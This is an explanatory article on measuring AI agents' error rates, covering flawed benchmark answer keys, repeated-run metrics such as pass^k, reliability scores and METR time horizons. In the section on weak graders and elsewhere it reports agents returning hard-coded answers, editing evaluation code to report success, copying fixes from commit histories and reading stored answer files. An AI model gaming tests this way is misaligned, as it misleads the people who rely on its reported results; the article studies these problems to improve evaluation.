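The number λ controls how much weight the machine gets. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, because the machine's average mistake appears in both samples and cancels out. A good choice of λ also guarantees that the estimate is at least as precise as human checking alone. In the invoice example, human checking alone requires 9,600 checks. Setting λ to 1 would roughly double that number, while the best value, about 0.3, reduces it to about 7,000.

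The saving is modest and depends on how closely the machine's verdicts match the person's. If the machine's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, the company would need only about 1,800 human checks. If the machine's verdicts carried no information, the company would need as many human checks as it would without the machine, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms.

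The method has two weaknesses for small error rates. The checked invoices must come from the same mix as the rest, or the estimate can be biased. Also, a sample of 300 with a 1% error rate contains only about three errors. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the usual bell-curve approximation is less accurate when there are few human labels, and points to resampling methods instead. These help with the interval, but three errors still provide little information about the error rate.

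A simpler approach is to have people recheck every item the grader marked wrong. In the test of 10,000 invoices, this takes 288 checks and removes all 198 false alarms. Most audits of AI benchmarks work roughly like this.

### What audits of coding tests found

In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report and the code of a real open-source project, and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the project's own repair. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 it judged good, which became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed.

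By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole test.

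The most common fault was that tests checked for details missing from the bug report. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if the model gave its function a different name. In another problem, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI also found a fault that can inflate scores. Every leading model it probed could recite the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. With a score of 80.9%, the test could be at fault for most of the 19.1% of problems left unsolved, but the model could also have passed some problems only because it had memorised the fixes.

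OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

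If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, and models may sometimes guess the unstated requirements. Models may also have passed by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

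### How cleaning changes the scores

τ-bench simulates a customer service desk, where an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders under a company policy. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. In one retail task, the official solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In one airline task, it gave a customer a $150 certificate to which the customer was not entitled. Other tasks told the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had two on file, and accepted only one of them.

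They estimate that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They then corrected the tasks and retested three models, averaging over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
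| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5's error rate fell from 54.7% to 21.1%, moving it from last place to first. Part of the improvement may come from easier tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues also added detail to vague instructions. Still, a company choosing between these models on the original scores would have picked the wrong one.

Rabanser and colleagues were stricter. They dropped the 24 of the 50 airline tasks that contained errors and used the other 26 to study 14 models. Accuracy rose for all the models, and calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, also improved markedly. A model that solves a task correctly and with confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Bad answer keys can therefore make a model's confidence seem a worse guide to its errors than it is, which matters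 to anyone who wants the model to hand doubtful cases to a person. They also distort tests of consistency. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that faults in the airline tasks had caused an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often leading agents succeed five times out of five.

Not every test has this many errors. *ATBench* (2026) is a set of 1,000 records of AI agents' behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe. Two members of the project reviewed every record before release and changed five verdicts, or 0.5%. Outsiders might have found more errors, but the result suggests that answer-key error rates well below 1% are achievable, at least for yes-or-no labels with a full human review.

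### What models still get wrong on easy questions

When scores on a test level off at around 95%, developers usually blame the answer key for the remaining errors and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was fair. They gave several leading models sample questions from fifteen older tests of skills such as school arithmetic, reading and simple logic, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the keys, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the resulting tests platinum benchmarks.

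Faulty answer keys caused many of the measured errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, cleaning reduced the average number of model errors from 18.8 in 300 questions to 4.3 in the remaining 273, which lowered the average error rate from 6.3% to 1.6%. On GSM8K, a slightly harder set, the rate fell from 3.4% to 1.9%. But on a test of what pronouns refer to, only 10% of the errors came from flaws in the test.

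OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made the fewest errors of any model, 23 in 3,000 questions. Most of the models, including the newer o3-mini, failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Clean tests also make recurring errors easier to find, because they aren't buried among hundreds of false alarms. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time.

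These models all date from January 2025 or earlier. The more capable ones generally made fewer errors, so current models probably do better, but the cleaned tests are too small to show by how much. Each has between 100 and 274 questions, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score would only put the error rate below 1% to 3%, depending on the test. On the corrected τ-bench, GPT-5, from August 2025, still failed about a fifth of the airline tasks, though those tasks take many steps and are much harder than school arithmetic.

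Researchers have begun to clean up expert-level tests too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests based on written policies, describes a project that sorted the exam's questions into verified, revised and uncertain ones. A few wrong answers in a test's key make little difference while models still fail a large share of the questions. They will matter much more if scores reach the high nineties, and finding them will be expensive because only specialists can check the answers.

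### Graders that pass bad work

A grader that misses errors makes a system look better than it is. Engineers most often chose "tests that check too little" as the main fault for 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. Agents can also exploit weak graders. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents returned hard-coded answers or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

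Even when the tests work as intended, code that passes them may not be usable. METR's 2025 *Research Update* looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it estimated by also giving them human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. LeadDev puts the rejection rate between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

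If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers reject half of that work, only 30% of its output is acceptable, so its error rate is 70% rather than 40%. But while some of the rejected code was functionally wrong or broke something else, some was only untidy, which may not matter to a company that just needs a working script. METR also notes that the models got one attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The one-attempt figure is still the relevant one for work that is used without review.

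### Whether checking only the failures flatters the models

In many of these audits, reviewers look for mistakes in the answer key mainly where a model failed. They fix cases where a correct answer was marked wrong but leave wrong answers that the grader accepted, so the corrected error rate can only go down.

The objection is correct, and the invoice example shows the size of the effect. Rechecking the 288 failures leaves 90 real errors, so the company would report an error rate of 0.9%. That is much closer to the true rate of 1% than the original 2.9% was. But if the grader had detected only half of the errors, the company would report 0.5%. The bias depends on how many errors the grader misses, so it is small for arithmetic with a single right answer and potentially large for code whose tests cover few cases.

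Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody inspects a question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data engineering test, started from the failures of only one agent. Correcting a test this way may favour that agent, since flaws that only hurt other agents stay in the test.

Reviewers may also be too willing to excuse a model once they know it failed. To limit this, OpenAI had its engineers assess each SWE-Bench Pro task themselves before reading the automatic analysis, but the engineers still knew that a filter had marked the task as suspicious. Reviewers make ordinary mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another team's corrected version and found one disagreement, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

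The τ-bench audit is the best evidence that the improvement in scores is mostly real. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task, not only those a model had failed, and the scores still rose, in one case by more than 30 points.

A harder problem is that cleaning removes ambiguous questions, which real users often ask. Vendrow and colleagues dropped 86 of 250 questions from one reading test. This is reasonable for testing whether a model makes mistakes on clear questions, but the resulting error rate doesn't apply to a job in which a third of the requests are unclear. A company would need to keep such requests in its test and decide what counts as a good response, which might be to ask what the customer meant.

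The bias from checking only failures is easier to fix. Reviewers can check a random sample of the passes along with the failures, without knowing which is which. In the invoice example, the grader passed 9,712 invoices, and 10 of them were wrong. A random sample of 3,000 passes would contain about three of these errors, enough to show that the grader misses some but too few to estimate the total precisely.

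## Running the same task many times

A test that gives each task once can measure how often a system fails, but not whether it would fail the same tasks again. Finding that out takes repeated runs, which researchers summarise with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, then:

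> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average of these values over its tasks.

Suppose two invoice agents are both 90% accurate. A steady agent always fails the same tenth of the invoices, while an erratic agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing any invoice. Eight runs separate them:

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 90% |
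| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 90% | 99.999999% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

An accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 between 43% and 90%. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 is between 92% and 99%, so the share of tasks that go wrong at least once in eight runs can still range from 1% to 7.7%.

Pass@k suits tasks whose answers can be checked, for example by a program that verifies mathematical proofs, because one success is then enough. Pass^k suits recurring tasks, such as processing a supplier's monthly invoice. If the company processes each invoice only once, the residual error rate is 10% for both agents.

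Estimating pass^k from a few runs by raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high a figure on average. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, squaring 80% gives a pass^2 of 64%. The unbiased estimate is the chance that two different runs picked at random from the five both succeeded, which is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%.

The steady agent is usually easier to deploy, because the company can learn which invoices to give to clerks. But repetition can remove random errors. If the company runs the erratic agent three times on each invoice and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, even if the wrong runs always agree. With five runs it falls to 0.9%. At ten cents a run and $500 per error, going from one run to three costs an extra 20 cents per invoice and avoids about $36 in expected losses. Voting doesn't reduce the steady agent's errors. It also works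 only if the company can compare the answers before any payment is sent.

Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of these tasks on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Six successes don't show that an agent always solves a task, though, because an agent that solves it 90% of the time has a 53% chance of six successes in a row. A system that is 97% accurate may also have a quite different split between consistent and occasional failures.

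### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, used repeated runs to study reliability separately from accuracy. They drew four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
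| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the wording of the instructions changes |
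| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are, in tasks that have any |

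They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after they dropped the flawed ones. Their protocol was to run each task five times, with the models' random sampling turned off where possible. Some variation still remains, for instance because of rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

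GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The testers also made tools fail, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models having more ways to solve a task.

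Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than technical faults did. Most leading models handled the rewording on τ-bench, but several lost substantial accuracy on GAIA. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can run an entirely different web search.

The good results on faults are weak evidence, because the test was easy. The testers triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls. But in their published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls.

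Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the latest models. Good calibration alone is not enough to flag doubtful cases. An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it is likely to fail. On safety, recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

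Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which adds models from spring 2026, reports the same general pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The τ-bench results look better, as a comparison of Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* with Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows:

| Metric on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
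|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### What the consistency score counts

The preprint of February 2026 contained a mistake in the outcome-consistency score. Princeton's *Methodology* page from March gives the original formula for a task with *K* runs, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

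> consistency = 1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Here p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance, which divides by *K* − 1. For yes-or-no results, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the ratio of s² to p̂(1 − p̂) is 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Each of these tasks gets a score of −0.25, which the program raised to zero, while a task with identical results on all runs scored 1.

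The average was therefore the share of tasks with identical results on every run. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14 tasks out of 26. The early summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, which has the same meaning.

Four readers spotted the mistake, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML uses a new formula:

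> consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

A task now scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. This is an improvement, because four successes in five no longer score the same as three. But the score still depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues say that it isolates inconsistency from capability. An agent's accuracy sets a minimum for its average score, which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.88 at 97% and 0.96 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, an agent whose errors are all random will therefore score almost as well as one whose errors all recur.

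An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranking, the top three agents solve only 20% to 35% of the tasks. While checking the GAIA set-up, Princeton found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. An agent that fails all five runs for that reason gets full marks for consistency, so a fault in the test software could raise its score. In the same check, Princeton found that agents could sometimes reach the official answers in a stored file or on public websites. It has since blocked both routes.

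The comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 shows how much the score can miss. The published figures fit three runs per task, not five. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.829 matches 21 tasks with identical results and 5 with mixed results. For GPT-5.2, the split is 20 and 6, so consistency improved by a single task.

But the same figures imply that the number of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19, and that the number failed on all three fell from 7 or 8 to 2 or 3. Pass^3 rose from just under half to about 70%. Most of the improvement came from tasks moving from "always fails" to "always succeeds", which doesn't change the consistency score. Pass^k is the better measure for a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over.

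### What 26 tasks and five runs can show

Twenty-six tasks are too few for fine distinctions. If GPT-5.5 gave identical results on 21 of them, the exact 95% interval for its share of such tasks runs from 61% to 93%. An agent that passed every run could also have tasks outside the sample that it always fails. By the exact version of the rule of three, passing all 26 tasks only puts the share of these always-failed tasks below 11%, and passing all 165 GAIA tasks would put it below 1.8%. Running the same tasks again does not lower either bound.

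Running each task only a few times can also miss random errors. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each attempt, it has about a 27% chance of passing all 130 attempts in a test that runs 26 tasks five times each.

With *T* tasks and *K* runs of each, the uncertainty in the estimated error rate is:

> variance = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / T

If a company has a fixed number of runs, it can estimate the error rate most precisely by running each task once and using as many tasks as possible. Repeats show what kind of errors the system makes, and the company can limit them to the tasks that failed. At 97% accuracy, 1,000 invoices produce about 30 failures, and rerunning each of these ten times takes 300 more runs. Nearly all the reruns will fail if the errors recur on the same invoices, but only about 3% will fail if errors are equally likely on every invoice.

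### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The overall reliability score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Within consistency, outcomes, actions and resources also count equally, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent whose results went from completely erratic to perfectly repeatable would gain just 0.11, the same as if its resource use had improved that much. According to an outside review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, the right weights depend on the job, and the study offers little guidance on choosing them. The review also raises the possibility that some metrics are correlated, in which case the total would count the same quality twice.

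Another problem with comparing reliability to accuracy is that reliability has less room to improve. In Princeton's combined results for both tests, the least accurate agent solves only 16.7% of tasks but has a reliability of 0.69. It scores 0.92 on robustness, because that score compares an agent only with its own normal accuracy. The most accurate agent solves 80.0% of tasks and has a reliability of 0.85. It fails about a quarter as many tasks as the weaker agent, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half as large. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

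Most of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which is 0.43 for the weaker agent and 0.81 for the stronger one. Higher accuracy alone can produce a gain like this. An agent that stated 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 at the lower accuracy and 0.83 at the higher one, though its confidence would not help predict which tasks it would fail. The two agents' discrimination scores are 0.57 and 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The overall score can therefore understate progress in one respect and overstate it in another, so the separate metrics are a better guide.

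Robustness scores also become hard to interpret when errors are rare. If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 99% to 96%, its robustness is still 0.97, even though it now makes four times as many errors.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. This is a good reason, but it also applies to their safety score, which is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on τ-bench even though the automatic judge found a violation in 6.4% of its runs, with an average severity between medium and high. A company would learn more from a count of the severe violations that a person had checked.

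In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues consider whether consistency will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. This is a judgement, and the break-even rule gives a different threshold for each job. Their study includes no model released after May 2026.

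### Changing the words or the format

Customers phrase the same request in different ways, and running identical instructions many times leaves out this common source of variation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions from four datasets. Even with random sampling turned off, the answers varied substantially when only the wording changed. A model like this could score very well on pass^k with a fixed instruction and still give some customers wrong answers because of how they worded the request.

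Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, measure this kind of variation by comparing runs of the same task in pairs. Their score for outcomes is the share of pairs in which both runs pass or both fail. If every run has the same success rate *p*, the expected score is:

> p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The steady agent from the earlier example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.82. Doubling this score and subtracting 1 gives the corrected score of Rabanser and colleagues, apart from small-sample effects, so the two studies measure nearly the same thing on different scales.

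Raj and colleagues also propose a significance test, whose null hypothesis is that the agent is perfectly consistent. The test is of little use for pass-or-fail results, because a single disagreement disproves perfect consistency, and with no disagreements the test statistic is zero divided by zero. A company needs to know whether disagreements are rarer than a rate it can tolerate. If an agent gave the same result across all wordings on each of 500 tasks, the rule of three would put the share of tasks with disagreements below 0.6%, at least for the number of wordings tested.

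The theory behind the test also assumes that all tasks in a benchmark have the same underlying consistency, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks, never solved others and was erratic on the rest. A paraphrase can also subtly change what a task requires, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge, so some answers that seem inconsistent may be correct responses to different requests.

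The experiments are more useful than the test. Raj and colleagues ran two agents, one based on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2, on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that involve calling software functions, and 64 data-processing tasks. They paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. Agreement between pairs of runs was mostly 75% to 90%. On a subset of 50 coding tasks, paraphrasing the instructions up to ten times lowered accuracy only gradually.

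Changes to the agents' environment could hurt performance far more. In one version of the coding test, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker, and the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to about 25%, though with a wide margin of error. The agent still used much the same tools, but in a different order.

The worst result came when the function-calling tasks required a different data format, XML instead of JSON, and the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy dropped to 0.1%. It produced XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. The same function calls worked in JSON, so repeating the JSON runs any number of times would not have revealed the failure.

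## Success rates by length of task

An agent that completes five-minute jobs almost every time may fail half the time on jobs that take a person a day. METR therefore describes each AI model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. The best-known figures are 50% horizons. A company that can tolerate errors on only 1% of its tasks needs the 99% horizon, which METR does not publish. Anyone can extrapolate one from the published figures, but the result depends mostly on the curve they assume.

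### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays people to do its tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people complete it in one hour and four hours, its length is two hours. If nobody has completed a task, METR uses an expert's estimate.

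Each agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. A March 2026 note by METR on its modelling choices gives the formula, which can be written as:

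> success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds at a rate *p* gives:

> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket is 1/4.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person new to the project would need, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people, and an employee who already knows the project would often need less than two hours.

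*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

By early 2026, the newest models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in January that its enlarged task set had few tasks that the latest models could not do.

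Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

This progress does not extend equally to all kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a more open-ended part of the update, in which models designed new AI tests and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar". In earlier work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because the models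 saw poorly. A 27-hour horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can click through an accounting system.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

The simplest way to extrapolate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

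> success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The horizon at a success rate *p* is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

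METR's logistic curve gives a different 99% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and β is about 0.86. The 99% horizon is then about 1/207 of the 50% horizon, because 99^(1/β) is about 207.

Both curves fit the middle of the data, and Ord found that they described the 2025 results about equally well overall. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the half-life curve predicts 71% success on tasks of 13.5 hours, and the logistic curve predicts 64%. On tasks of 23 minutes, the predictions are 99% and 97.5%, so the error rates differ by a factor of 2.5. On five-minute tasks, the predicted error rates are 0.2% and 0.7%.

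The Weibull curve generalises the half-life curve by letting the failure rate fall or rise as a task goes on. In its March note, METR also tries a Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on very easy tasks. In the table, every curve except the half-life is fitted to the same fivefold gap and then applied to a 27-hour horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon for a 27-hour agent |
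|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 1/69 | 23 minutes |
| Logistic | 1/207 | 8 minutes |
| Weibull | 1/408 | 4 minutes |
| Cauchy | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ | effectively zero |

The size of the gap also matters. The logistic curve gives 16 minutes for a fourfold gap and about 4 minutes for a sixfold gap.

This kind of extrapolation gives untrustworthy results when applied to people. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a Weibull fit by Gus Hamilton with a shape of 0.37 for METR's human testers, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models. A shape of 1 would mean a constant failure rate. According to Ord, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of 1.5 hours. Together, these figures imply a human 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. METR's testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so a curve fitted to their failures is not a useful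 measure of how reliably a professional does a five-minute job.

### What a measured 99% horizon would need

One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If the tasks were too alike, the test could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in real use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

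By the rule of three, an agent must complete at least about 300 tasks without an error to show that its error rate is below 1%. An agent whose true error rate is 1% would make about three errors in 300 tasks, and three errors are compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. The suite METR used in early 2026 had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and 66 of them came from a special set of very short tasks. A perfect score on those 66 would only show that the error rate on them is below 4.4%.

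METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. METR wrote this before the 27-hour result, but even measuring a 99% horizon of 23 minutes would require hundreds of tasks much shorter than those METR has been adding.

#### A few easy failures change the whole curve

The March note by METR shows how much results on short tasks affect the logistic curve. It recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change can only improve the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over 2 hours.

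A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks are so unlikely under such a curve that they flatten the fit. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. The horizon formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds using the figures from before the change and about four minutes using those from after it.

The note also includes an alternative curve capped at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Research on human reliability, which puts such failures at one in 200 to one in 100, inspired the choice. Under this curve, no agent has a 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. If the cap were 98.9%, no agent would have a 99% horizon either. For a company with short, routine jobs, the cap matters far more than the length of the tasks the agent can sometimes finish.

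#### Human time is a rough measure of difficulty

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take three minutes.

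The estimates of 23, 8 and 4 minutes all fall within this flat stretch, where a tiny change in an agent's success rate could move its 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Reporting the error rate on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would be more informative.

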